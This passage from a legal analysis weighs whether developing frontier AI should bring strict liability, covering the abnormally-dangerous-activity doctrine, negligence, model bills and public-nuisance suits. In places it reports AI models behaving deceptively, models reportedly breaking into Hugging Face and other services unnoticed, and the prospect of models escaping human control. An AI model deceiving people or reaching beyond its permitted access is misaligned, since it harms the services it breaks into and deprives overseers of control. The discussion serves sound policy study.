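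This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that a negligence suit would work. Several companies had handled the car, and nobody had established which of them was to blame for the lid. A plaintiff who cannot find out may lose even if everyone agrees that someone was careless. Posner treated *Siegler* as a special case because petrol fires destroy evidence, but evidence can also be missing for more ordinary reasons. Under the third Restatement, a court could hold that carrying hazardous freight is common usage and never reach the question of care.

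### Harm of the right kind

Under section 519 of the second Restatement, someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable only for "the kind of harm, the possibility of which makes the activity abnormally dangerous".

The usual illustration is *Foster v. Preston Mill*, a Washington case from 1954. A lumber company was blasting to build a road, a little over two miles from a mink ranch. The blasting frightened the mother mink so badly that they killed their newborn young. The trial court awarded the rancher damages, but the state's supreme court reversed. Blasting carries strict liability because flying debris and shock waves can injure people and damage buildings. The vibrations at the ranch were mild and caused a loss only because mink are so nervous.

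This limit matters most when one activity involves several dangers. If a petrol tanker overturns and its load catches fire, the company is strictly liable in a state that follows *Siegler*. If the same tanker rolls backwards over a cyclist without spilling any petrol, the cyclist would have to prove negligence, because a lorry full of sand could have done the same. A plaintiff must therefore identify what makes the activity abnormally dangerous and show that this danger injured her.

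### Makers and sellers

Posner also objected in the rail-car case that the yard had sued a manufacturer. Abnormal dangerousness, he wrote, is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The relevant activity was carrying acrylonitrile through a populated area, and Cyanamid was in the business of making it. A manufacturer does not become strictly liable under this rule merely because its product is dangerous in somebody else's hands, even if the danger is foreseeable. Posner cited a 1989 case in which the city of Bloomington, Indiana, had sued Monsanto for selling PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, to a Westinghouse factory whose waste polluted the city's sewers and landfill. The claim against Monsanto failed because the harm came from what the buyer did with the chemicals. A federal court in Missouri quoted Posner's line about substances and activities in 2019, in litigation over the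 weedkiller dicamba.

Gun makers benefit from the same distinction. In *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), a federal appeal court applying Illinois law held that selling handguns is not an ultrahazardous activity. Firing a gun may be very dangerous, but selling one injures nobody until another person decides to shoot. Maryland's highest court also rejected the theory in *Kelley v. R.G. Industries* (1985), but it held makers of cheap, easily hidden handguns strictly liable on a separate ground. The state legislature abolished that liability three years later. Since 2005 a federal statute has blocked most suits against gun makers and dealers over criminal misuse of their products.

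The best argument for sparing makers is that they have less control. A company that stores or carries a chemical can choose where to keep it and how to move it, and the maker often cannot. But the maker decides how much to produce and whether to produce something safer. Posner conceded there would be an argument for making manufacturers strictly liable if a safer substitute for acrylonitrile were feasible. Manufacturers can also face claims under product liability, a separate branch of tort law, but those generally require a defect in the product or its warnings.

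### Doing less of a dangerous thing

Posner cited a 1980 article by Shavell for the idea that strict liability can lead people to do less of a dangerous activity. Negligence seldom has this effect, because courts rarely ask whether, for example, a car trip was worth making. In Shavell's example, careful driving costs a motorist $50 a trip in time and effort, and even a careful trip causes $70 of expected harm to others, so the full cost of the trip is $120. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do.

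Suppose the trip is worth $90 to the motorist. Under a negligence rule, he spends $50 on care and ignores the remaining $70 of expected harm, because a careful driver owes nothing. He makes the trip and gains $40, but he and the people he endangers together lose $30. Under strict liability, he expects to pay $120 for a trip worth $90, so he stays at home. A trip worth $150 goes ahead under either rule.

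More generally, if *b* is the benefit of a trip, *c* the cost of care and *h* the expected harm that remains despite care, a trip is worth making only if *b* is greater than *c* + *h*. A negligence rule lets the motorist profit from every trip for which *b* is greater than *c*. These thresholds differ by *h*, so negligence works well for activities that care makes safe and badly for those that stay dangerous. Courts therefore have a reason to ask how much risk remains after reasonable care.

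Shavell argues that strict liability also leads people to take better care. A court can sometimes work out how fast a driver was going but rarely how often he checked his mirrors, and a negligence rule does nothing to encourage precautions that no court can observe. Under strict liability, a blasting firm pays for all the damage it causes, so it will spend $1,000 on a safety barrier that prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but not another $1,000 on a second barrier that would prevent only $500. The court needs to know only how much harm the blast did, not what each barrier would cost or prevent.

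Strict liability can weaken victims' incentive to protect themselves. Pedestrians who expect drivers to pay for their injuries have less financial reason to wear reflective clothing at night. Shavell thinks this effect is small when the danger is physical, because people want to avoid breaking a leg even if they would be compensated for it.

Benefits to outsiders are a more serious complication. In another of his examples, a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to people who do not pay for it, so the firm should ideally pay $4,000. It pays $1,000 too much under strict liability and $4,000 too little under negligence. But if the outside benefits were $4,500, the ideal payment would be $500, and negligence would come closer to it. Ramakrishnan relies on such benefits to defend negligence as the main rule for AI.

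### The argument against the common-usage bar

If strict liability is meant to control risk, there seems to be little reason to exempt common activities. A blasting firm deciding whether to improve staff training compares the cost with the damages it would avoid, and the result is the same whether it is the only blaster in town or one of fifty. Shavell adds that the exemption does the most harm where accidents are most frequent. If keeping a poisonous snake were as dangerous to neighbours as driving is to cyclists, the law would hold a handful of snake owners strictly liable but not millions of drivers. Vehicle accidents in the United States killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in 2015. Shavell thinks even the reverse rule, with strict liability only for common activities, would be an improvement, though he would rather drop the distinction.

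He traces the bar to the advisers who worked on the 1938 Restatement and argues that they invented it rather than finding it in the cases. He found no equivalent abroad. In *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery had polluted a water supply in a part of England where people had tanned leather for centuries. The House of Lords did not hold the tannery liable, because it could not have foreseen the pollution, but said that common practice in the industry would not have been an excuse. Since a 1930 decision about a delivery truck that hit a girl, French courts have held people strictly liable for harm done by almost any object under their control. In Germany, strict liability comes mostly from statutes, similar to the one the US Congress passed for nuclear accidents.

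Posner defended the bar by reasoning that when nearly everybody does something, it is probably valuable and people have probably learned to do it safely. George Fletcher's idea that people owe nothing for risks they impose equally on one another also offers some support, since common risks are often mutual. These are good reasons to count common usage as one factor among several, as the second Restatement did, but they don't justify an absolute bar. Driving is common, yet it kills pedestrians, who pose no comparable danger to drivers. The bar also means that a dangerous new activity can escape strict liability by spreading, even as the total harm it does grows.

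### Justice between the parties

Shavell treats damages as a price that influences behaviour. The judges who developed the rule often appealed to fairness instead. Blackburn thought it "reasonable and just" that a man who brings a danger onto his land should pay when it escapes and harms his neighbour. Hale wrote that the burden should fall, "as a matter of abstract justice", on whichever of two innocent parties had made the harm possible. Neither argument depends on liability reducing the number of reservoirs or tankers.

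This account has difficulty explaining what a careful person has done wrong. Prosser thought the question was misguided and defended strict liability as "social engineering". The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue that strict liability gives redress to people whom someone else has exposed to a well-known and substantial risk, even if that person took care. *Just Strict Liability* criticises them for not explaining what makes a risk substantial enough.

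The article's answer is that the wrong lies in handing a job over to something that cannot look out for people. This fits blasting and reservoirs well. It also explains, without relying on the number of drivers, why negligence governs ordinary driving, because a driver who sees a child near the kerb can slow down in case she runs out. But it probably covers too much, since the article applies it even when the risk is low. The Restatements reserve strict liability for serious dangers, whereas the article's answer would seem to extend it to a garden sprinkler on a timer that ruins a neighbour's firewood.

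The economic and justice accounts can lead to different results in the same case. Posner refused strict liability for the acrylonitrile spill partly because he doubted it would change how anyone shipped the chemical. On the justice account, that doubt is not decisive, because a company that sends a toxic liquid past other people's homes for its own profit may owe them compensation even if there was no better route. That argument would have been stronger coming from the residents who had to leave their homes than from a railway company with a contract to handle the cars.

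## Does developing frontier AI count as abnormally dangerous?

Posner wrote that activities, rather than substances, are abnormally dangerous, so a court considering frontier AI would have to decide which activity it was judging. A developer trains a model and usually uses it internally. The developer may then offer the model to customers through an online service or publish its weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone with powerful enough computers run the model. Strict liability fits some of these activities better than others.

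### From training to published weights

Training a frontier model most resembles storing water in the reservoir in *Rylands v. Fletcher*. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls, and outsiders are harmed only if somebody steals the weights or the model escapes. A plaintiff could easily show that training frontier models is uncommon, but she would have no record of training accidents, whereas dynamite has a long record of accidents.

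Internal use carries similar risks. Ramakrishnan explains that developers use their most powerful models inside the company, mainly to speed up AI research. He thinks this could become seriously dangerous because some of these models have behaved deceptively and training that rewards long-range planning may make deception more common. No customer is involved at this stage, so the developer can't blame one for what happens.

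In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and several other services. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The known losses were minor and consisted mostly of answers to a test of hacking skill. They would be a poor basis for a strict liability claim, because the third Restatement requires a risk of physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to tangible property. The break-ins are more useful as evidence that a developer can lose control of a model without noticing.

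A developer that offers a model as an online service runs it on its own or rented computers, so it can watch for dangerous requests, retrain the model and suspend accounts. These precautions reduce the remaining risk, which weakens the argument for strict liability. But running the model also makes the developer look less like the gun makers in *Martin* and *Kelley*, where the courts refused to treat selling handguns as abnormally dangerous. A gun maker no longer has the gun when someone fires it, while the developer runs the model for each customer request.

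Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or correct the model, and malicious users can easily strip out the safeguards. More danger remains despite care than with other kinds of release, but the developer is now clearly a supplier, and courts rarely hold suppliers liable under this rule. Victims may also be unable to prove which model an attacker used, because the developer has no log of the attacker's requests. Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would therefore encourage companies to publish weights. Under negligence, they would at least have to consider that a jury might blame them for choosing the riskier kind of release.

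Some consequences of publishing a model fall outside both rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines Chinese companies learning from a model Meta has published. The extra competition leads OpenAI to take less care, and OpenAI's next model hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that injury, so Weil accepts that publication may need direct regulation.

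### Henson's algorithm and Weil's frontier models

Renee Henson, a law professor, made an early case for strict liability in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024). She compares AI to nuclear power because the creators of both admitted that they did not fully understand how much harm their technology could do. She argues that negligence works badly for such a technology because a court has to decide which dangers a careful developer would have foreseen, and developers themselves often can't predict what their systems will do.

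Her main example is a widely used tool that selects patients for extra medical care and favoured White patients over Black patients, a harm far less severe than extinction. She applies the six factors of the second Restatement to the tool and concludes that it arguably counts as abnormally dangerous.

The example is weak on the most important factor, which is whether the danger persists despite reasonable care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a tool of this kind in 2019 and traced its bias to the use of past medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Using a different measure removed most of the bias. If the maker can largely correct a fault, reasonable care can remove most of the danger. A patient harmed by the tool would therefore have a better claim in negligence.

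Henson would also change the test by dropping the factor of place and the factor of common usage, which Shavell criticised on other grounds. Dropping place makes sense for AI, since explosives are safer in a desert than in a city but a hostile program can reach both. She would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance modelled on the law for nuclear power stations. Her proposal is narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only injuries to people and property from abnormally dangerous uses of AI.

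In passages from his academic work that he quoted to an online critic, Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not common usage, because it takes enormous computing power. The third Restatement also requires that the risk remain "highly significant" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks the evidence supports this conclusion, though he expects the point to be controversial.

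His reason is that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A model's behaviour emerges from training rather than being written line by line, and tests can cover only some of the situations in which it will be used. Posner could blame the rail car leak on a failure to inspect the lid, but there may be no equivalent inspection for a model. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of Weil's proposals, accordingly suggests strict liability for systems with "unpredictable and uncontrollable properties" rather than for AI in general.

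Weil acknowledges that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation", and that courts applying existing law mechanically would probably not do it.

The answer depends heavily on how a judge describes the activity. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a sceptical essay, says AI may be hard to distinguish in practice from old-fashioned software. Millions of people write software, but only a few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model, so the activity is common under the first description and rare under the second. In *Siegler*, Hale distinguished hauling petrol from carrying it in a car's tank, and a judge could separate frontier models from ordinary software in a similar way.

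### A court would first have to believe in the risk

The argument for strict liability is circular when the danger is extinction. Weil says courts should classify frontier AI as abnormally dangerous if they are persuaded that it poses a significant risk of human extinction. But people disagree about whether it does, and the classification cannot help settle that disagreement.

When courts decided that blasting was dangerous, they had evidence of wrecked buildings. No comparable record can exist for human extinction, so a judge would have to rely on theoretical arguments, laboratory experiments, incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, and the opinions of experts who disagree with each other.

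A judge could find frontier AI development abnormally dangerous without believing that extinction was likely, because a severe harm can make even a small probability significant. A one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. But the same arithmetic would make almost any activity abnormally dangerous if someone could describe a remote way for it to end the world, so a sensible judge would first want evidence for the probability.

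The injury would also have to come from the danger that justified the classification. In *Foster*, the mink rancher lost because the risk of frightening mink was not why blasting carried strict liability. If a court called frontier AI abnormally dangerous because models might escape human control, a family whose son was harmed by following a chatbot's bad medical advice would face the same problem. The family of a patient who died when an escaped model disabled a hospital's equipment would have a much better claim.

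A plaintiff would probably do better to avoid the argument about extinction and rely on dangers that are easier to prove, such as cyberattacks on power grids or help with biological weapons. If she won, the developer would have to pay for those harms without proof of fault, but the court would not have ruled on the risk of extinction.

### Suppliers, spreading capabilities and unclear lines

Ramakrishnan considers a version of strict liability that covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen without human help. He finds this more plausible than strict liability for everything a model does, but still rejects it.

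One obstacle is the rule about suppliers, for which Ramakrishnan cites another gun case, *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985). A developer whose customer designs a pathogen could argue, as gun makers have, that the danger came from improper use. That argument would help a developer much less in a case of loss of control, where the model caused the harm on its own and nobody misused it. Weil's argument about unpredictable models mainly concerns loss of control.

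Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who said in April 2026 that the company's newest model, which was very capable at hacking, was "not a special model" and that Chinese open-source models would match it within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that as more developers build such models, it will become harder to call the activity uncommon.

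This prediction matters less than it may seem to. Fifty companies training frontier models would still be a tiny fraction of the community. But an activity also counts as common if it is pervasive, such as distributing gas through one company's pipes. An AI service used in most homes and offices might count as common even if only three companies provided it. Releasing a popular model could therefore become common usage while training one remained rare.

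Ramakrishnan's third objection concerns where to draw the line. Suppose a court decides that a model is abnormally dangerous if it can carry out a complex attack on critical infrastructure by itself. The court would then have to decide whether a model also qualifies if it can find flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. Ramakrishnan argues that a court should openly weigh the difference in how much harm these abilities are likely to cause, as it would in a negligence case, instead of hiding that difference in a definition.

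The objection has some force, but courts have drawn such lines for explosives and petrol without much trouble. A legislature could also limit strict liability to disasters above a certain size, so that it wouldn't have to define dangerous capabilities.

### Who gets the benefits?

Ramakrishnan's main objection is economic. Like the blasting firm in Shavell's example, AI developers create benefits for people who do not pay them. These benefits may be unusually large because people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. If developers must pay for all the harm their models cause, they may hold back models that would do more good than harm.

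Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $2 billion, after it paid for every reasonable precaution, and cause $4 billion of expected harm to other people. Society would gain $1 billion overall if the release also brought $3 billion of benefits that nobody paid the company for, but would lose $1 billion if those benefits were only $1 billion. The table shows what a company that cared only about money would do, assuming that it could pay any damages and that courts made no mistakes.

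| Liability rule | Outside benefits of $3 billion | Outside benefits of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the court looks only at precautions | Releases the model | Releases the model |
| Negligence, if the court also judges the decision to release | Releases the model | Holds it back |
| Strict liability | Holds it back | Holds it back |
| Strict liability, with a subsidy equal to the outside benefits | Releases the model | Holds it back |

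An English judge gave the traditional answer to this objection in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. If the engine did not earn enough to pay for the damage, he said, it was a mischief to the public and its owner should stop using it. Ramakrishnan replies that in real markets, useful products don't always earn enough to pay for the damage they cause. For example, he thinks liability has probably driven some valuable vaccines off the market.

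Weil accepts that AI may bring large external benefits but prefers to subsidise them through grants, tax credits or prizes. He argues that sparing developers from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy because it rewards risk as well as benefit. He adds that strict liability need not suppress many benefits if companies can make their models much safer without making them much less useful.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could measure the benefits of a technology with so many uses. He argues that even a generous subsidy would not change how a company trained its model to answer particular questions. Suppose a programmer asks for code that is almost always harmless but could help a criminal hurt someone. If the answer earns the company one cent and carries two cents of expected liability, the company is better off if its model refuses, however large its annual grant. Only a subsidy for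 that kind of answer would help, and Ramakrishnan thinks a legislature is unlikely to create one that detailed. His other examples include a question about the safe dose of a common medicine and a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, where a company facing strict liability might also prefer a model that says too little.

Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about everyday answers. But under a negligence standard, a jury would still have to weigh the same benefits that he thinks a government cannot measure. The jury would at least be considering one kind of answer, after seeing what it led to.

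His objection is weaker for the most dangerous capabilities. The public gains little when a chatbot explains to a stranger how to make a virus more contagious, so society loses little if fear of liability leads the developer to make the chatbot refuse. Hacking is a harder case, because people who defend computer networks need many of the same skills as attackers. Ramakrishnan thinks it may sometimes be right to publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking, if defenders would gain more than attackers. A strict liability rule that ignored this benefit would discourage the developer from publishing them.

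### Can negligence condemn the decision to build?

The table shows why it matters whether a court in a negligence case can judge the decision to release a model. If it can, a careful company may still be negligent for releasing something too dangerous. Otherwise, only strict liability makes the company take the remaining risk into account.

Weil has long argued that courts look only at precautions, and applied this argument to frontier AI in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript. Ramakrishnan quotes its claim that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". Weil writes that a negligence claim fails in such cases because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

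Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have taken the precaution of not releasing the model. He relies on *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, and on a remark by Lord Reid in *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 House of Lords case. A batsman had hit a ball out of a cricket ground and injured Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside. Lord Reid thought a court should consider how likely such an accident was and how serious the injury might be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. If people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he said, "it should not be played there at all."

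Applied to frontier AI, Lord Reid's remark directly contradicts Weil's claim, because a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows how to make the model safe. But Stone still lost. Balls had left the ground only about six times in some thirty years, and the Lords held that the risk was too small to make the club negligent. A plaintiff who relied on Lord Reid would still have to prove that the risk from frontier AI was substantial, much as she would under strict liability. American courts are also free to ignore his remark.

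Ramakrishnan thinks American juries would reach a similar result anyway. Judges rarely ask whether a car trip was worth making, he argues, partly because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving. No comparable norm allows a company to release an AI model that might behave dangerously in ways it can neither predict nor prevent. A company that offered this as an excuse would, in his view, risk punitive damages. He found no case in which an AI developer had done so. The developers who have answered such suits all claim to have taken reasonable precautions.

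That is a good argument about what negligence law permits, but it is less reassuring about what judges will do. Ramakrishnan cites commentary in the third Restatement that lets judges find no duty of care when a plaintiff objects to a company making a product at all. He also suggests that judges may need to dismiss many claims against AI developers early to protect the benefits of their models. A judge who dismissed claims too readily would keep the jury from deciding a question that Ramakrishnan trusts it to answer.

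Weil also objects that the duty of reasonable care requires only well-established safety practices, so it gives companies no reason to look for better ones. As van der Merwe and colleagues explained in Lawfare, courts do treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that US courts judge a company by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so meeting those standards is not always enough. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable although few tugs carried radios at the time. Radios already existed, however, and a court cannot easily require a precaution that nobody has invented.

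Plaintiffs would also have to prove causation. In a passage that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that if a developer skipped a month of safety tests, a victim would have to show that those tests would have prevented her injury. That may be impossible when nobody can trace how the model reached its decision.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement for plaintiffs who have good evidence of negligence. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. No one could prove that the normal dose would have been safe for her. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and one happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer negligence from an obvious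 malfunction alone, such as a chatbot urging a child to kill himself.

With these changes, negligence and strict liability would often lead to the same result. They would still differ if a company was right to release a dangerous model because its benefits outweighed its risks. The company would have to pay the people it injured under strict liability, but under negligence those people would bear the loss for everyone else's benefit, which is hard to defend if justice between the parties matters as well as deterrence.

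### What legislatures could change

A legislature can declare an activity abnormally dangerous without applying the Restatement tests. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, suggests that governments do this for some AI systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), he argues against building AI that matches or exceeds people in general ability.

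Aguirre's liability scheme, in an appendix to Keep the Future Human, covers advanced systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous. Anyone who created or operated one would be strictly liable for any harm it caused. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect full damages from any one of the companies responsible, and that company could then recover a share from the others. Weaker, narrower or less autonomous systems would qualify for safe harbours, under which ordinary fault-based rules would apply, giving companies a reason to build those systems instead.

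The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, takes a similar approach. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and exempts independent businesses that only use or resell their models. A company that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, even if someone else had modified the model.

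The bill would remove several obstacles a court would face. Common usage would no longer matter, developers would be liable as suppliers, and they could not argue that the model had acted on its own. Nobody would have to prove an extinction risk, because the bill applies to models capable of causing a catastrophe, and causing one would show that capability. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't be expected to prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories.

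The bill is broader than its title suggests because it counts all the deaths that a developer's models cause over twelve months, not just deaths from a single event. A chatbot consulted by hundreds of millions of people might contribute to 100 deaths in a year through mistaken diagnoses and conversations about suicide. The company would then be strictly liable for the everyday answers that worry Ramakrishnan. If the total were 99, the families would have to rely on other law. A per-event threshold would fit the bill's purpose better.

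Legislators have mostly addressed other problems. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The liability bills that Ramakrishnan lists respond mainly to harms from chatbots. One California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and another, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a federal right to sue developers based on product liability principles. California and New York also require frontier developers to publish their safety plans, which could give plaintiffs evidence of what a company had promised to do.

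Rhode Island's 2025 bill S 358 came closer to Weil's position. It would have made even careful developers liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model's conduct would have been a tort had a person done it.

Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, offered them immunity from some claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals used their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models worked and where they were known to fail. The immunity would not cover recklessness. California's SB 813, from the same year, originally offered a defence against some injury claims to developers who obtained safety certification from an approved private body. Such a safe harbour can encourage companies to meet a known standard, but it also gives them less reason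 to exceed it, which is a serious drawback if the standard is wrong about which dangers matter.

Congress has also considered limiting what states can do. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) responded to a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which he feared would leave a vacuum. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. New federal proposals followed in March 2026, but the United States still had no national law on AI liability, according to The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?*.

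Some reformers would rely on product liability instead. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would have states treat every frontier model as a "product", whether or not it has a physical form. The European Union already treats software, including AI, as a product in a revised directive that applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective, which may be difficult if a model works as its makers intended and someone misuses it. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability would probably not cover harm from a stolen model or from one that a developer uses only internally.

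In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, the law professor Kyle Logue proposes a federal compensation scheme modelled on workers' compensation. It would pay fixed benefits and bar state tort claims for the harms it covers.

The American Law Institute, which wrote the Restatement tests, also has a project on civil liability for AI. The project's reporter, or lead drafter, is Mark Geistfeld of New York University, whose own work has concentrated on product liability. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld 2026) argues that an injury caused by AI does not by itself show that the system malfunctioned, because consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect a product to be free of all risk. This argument depends on the buyer having been warned, so it offers little guidance about a bystander who never used the model.

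## Can a government sue over AI risk as a public nuisance?

Negligence and strict liability claims require an injury, but an attorney general can bring a public nuisance case to ask a judge to end a danger before it injures anyone. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked a court to find that distributing ChatGPT in the state is a public nuisance. The suit is mainly about suicide, violence and children's use of the chatbot, but it raises many of the same questions as a suit over extinction risk would.

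### What a public nuisance is

Section 821B of the second Restatement defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". Blocking a road and fouling a harbour are typical examples. The word "common" excludes many widespread injuries. If a factory pollutes a stream and spoils the water for fifty farms along it, that alone is not a public nuisance under the Restatement's commentary, because each farmer has lost something of his own. If the pollution also kills the fish, the whole community loses its fishing, so the factory has interfered with a public right.

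Section 821B also lists circumstances that can make an interference unreasonable. One is that the conduct significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience. Another is that a statute or regulation forbids the conduct. A third is that the conduct is continuing or has long-lasting effects, and the defendant knows or should know that it significantly affects the public right. The commentary's examples of interference with public safety include storing explosives, even if they never go off.

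A plaintiff must also connect the defendant to the nuisance. Many courts ask whether the defendant's conduct caused the harm and whether the defendant controlled the thing that caused it when the harm occurred. California's courts ask instead whether the defendant created or helped create the nuisance. Manufacturers do much better under the control test, because they usually give up control of a product when they sell it.

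### Who can sue, and what a judge can order

Public nuisance began as a crime in medieval England, where royal officials prosecuted people who encroached on the king's land or highways. Attorneys general later also asked judges to order the nuisance stopped. The government still doesn't need to identify an injured individual, because it sues over a right that belongs to the public. *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907) concerned fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee that were destroying forests and crops across the state line. The US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction even though it owned hardly any of the damaged land. Justice Holmes wrote that a state has its own interest in its earth and air, "behind the titles of its citizens".

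Unlike a government, a private plaintiff must show a special injury, meaning harm different in kind from that suffered by everyone else who shares the right. In an English case from the 1530s, a judge named Fitzherbert gave the example of a man who digs a ditch across the highway. A rider who falls into the ditch at night can sue, but only the king's officials can act for travellers who just have to find another route.

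The rule keeps thousands of people from suing over the same blocked road, but it can be hard to apply. After the tanker *Tamano* spilled oil off the coast of Maine, a federal judge ruled in 1973 that fishermen and clam diggers could sue for their lost catch. He dismissed claims by beach businesses that had lost customers, because he saw their loss as part of the general harm to the community.

The special-injury rule would exclude almost every private plaintiff from a public nuisance suit over extinction risk, because everyone faces the same harm. In late 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, seeking a halt to further AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* in the Russian trade publication Sostav. A group that based such a suit on public nuisance would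 have to show how the danger to its members differed from that to everyone else, or find a statute that let it sue on the public's behalf.

Governments usually want a remedy called abatement, in which a judge orders the defendant to stop, to clean up, or to pay for the clean-up. Unlike damages, abatement money pays for removing a continuing problem rather than for anyone's past losses, so the government need not prove what each victim suffered. This also means that abatement is useful only while there is still a problem to remove.

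### Paint and pills

Since the 1990s, governments have brought public nuisance suits against companies that sell harmful products. They have won some very large awards, but appeal courts have often overturned them.

Lawsuits over lead paint had opposite results in two states. Children who swallow flakes or dust from the paint can suffer brain damage, and millions of old houses still contain it. In 2006 a Rhode Island jury found three manufacturers liable for the state's contaminated houses. The state's supreme court reversed the verdict in 2008. It limited public rights to "indivisible resources shared by the public at large", such as air and water, and held that a poisoned child has suffered a private injury, however many other children have been poisoned. It also held that the manufacturers had no control over paint already on other people's walls.

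In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeal court took a much broader view. It treated housing as a community resource, comparable to the water supply, and did not make control of the paint a condition of liability. A trial judge had ordered three companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect and repair homes in ten cities and counties. The appeal court upheld their liability because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing that it could poison children; making or selling the paint would not have been enough. The court limited the order to houses built before 1951 because it found too little evidence of such promotion after that. The fund shrank to $409 million, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

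Opioid painkillers led to a much larger wave of suits. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million, later corrected to $465 million, for one year of a plan to treat addiction and prevent overdoses. The Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out the award in 2021. It said the state's nuisance law dealt with crimes and property conflicts, and had never covered making and marketing a lawful product. It also said the company no longer controlled its pills after selling them, and worried that a manufacturer could face endless liability for harm done long after a sale.

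In December 2024 Ohio's supreme court held that the state's product liability act had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of products. The ruling removed the legal basis for an award of about $650 million that two counties had won from the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart for filling suspicious prescriptions. Because the ruling rests on the wording of an Ohio statute, it has little bearing on states without a similar one. In October 2025 a federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about West Virginia law and revived a nuisance suit against three drug distributors.

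The American Law Institute's 1979 definition of public nuisance had helped plaintiffs. In 2020, however, the volume of its third Restatement on economic harm called public nuisance "an inapt vehicle" for complaints about products. That passage concerns private claims for financial loss, so it doesn't directly restrict an attorney general, but company lawyers can quote it to a judge who is deciding whether to extend the doctrine.

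### Greenhouse gases and social media

Climate change resembles extinction risk more closely than lead paint does, because the atmosphere is a shared resource and many companies contribute to the danger. In *AEP v. Connecticut* (2011), several states, New York City and three land trusts sued five large electricity producers under federal common law. They asked a judge to cap the producers' carbon dioxide emissions and lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

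The US Supreme Court split four to four on whether the plaintiffs could sue, which left in place a lower court's ruling that they could. It then unanimously rejected their federal claim because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency power over these emissions in the Clean Air Act. The justices held that this displaced the claim even if the agency had not yet set any limits. Justice Ginsburg added that an expert agency is better equipped than individual judges to decide how much pollution is acceptable.

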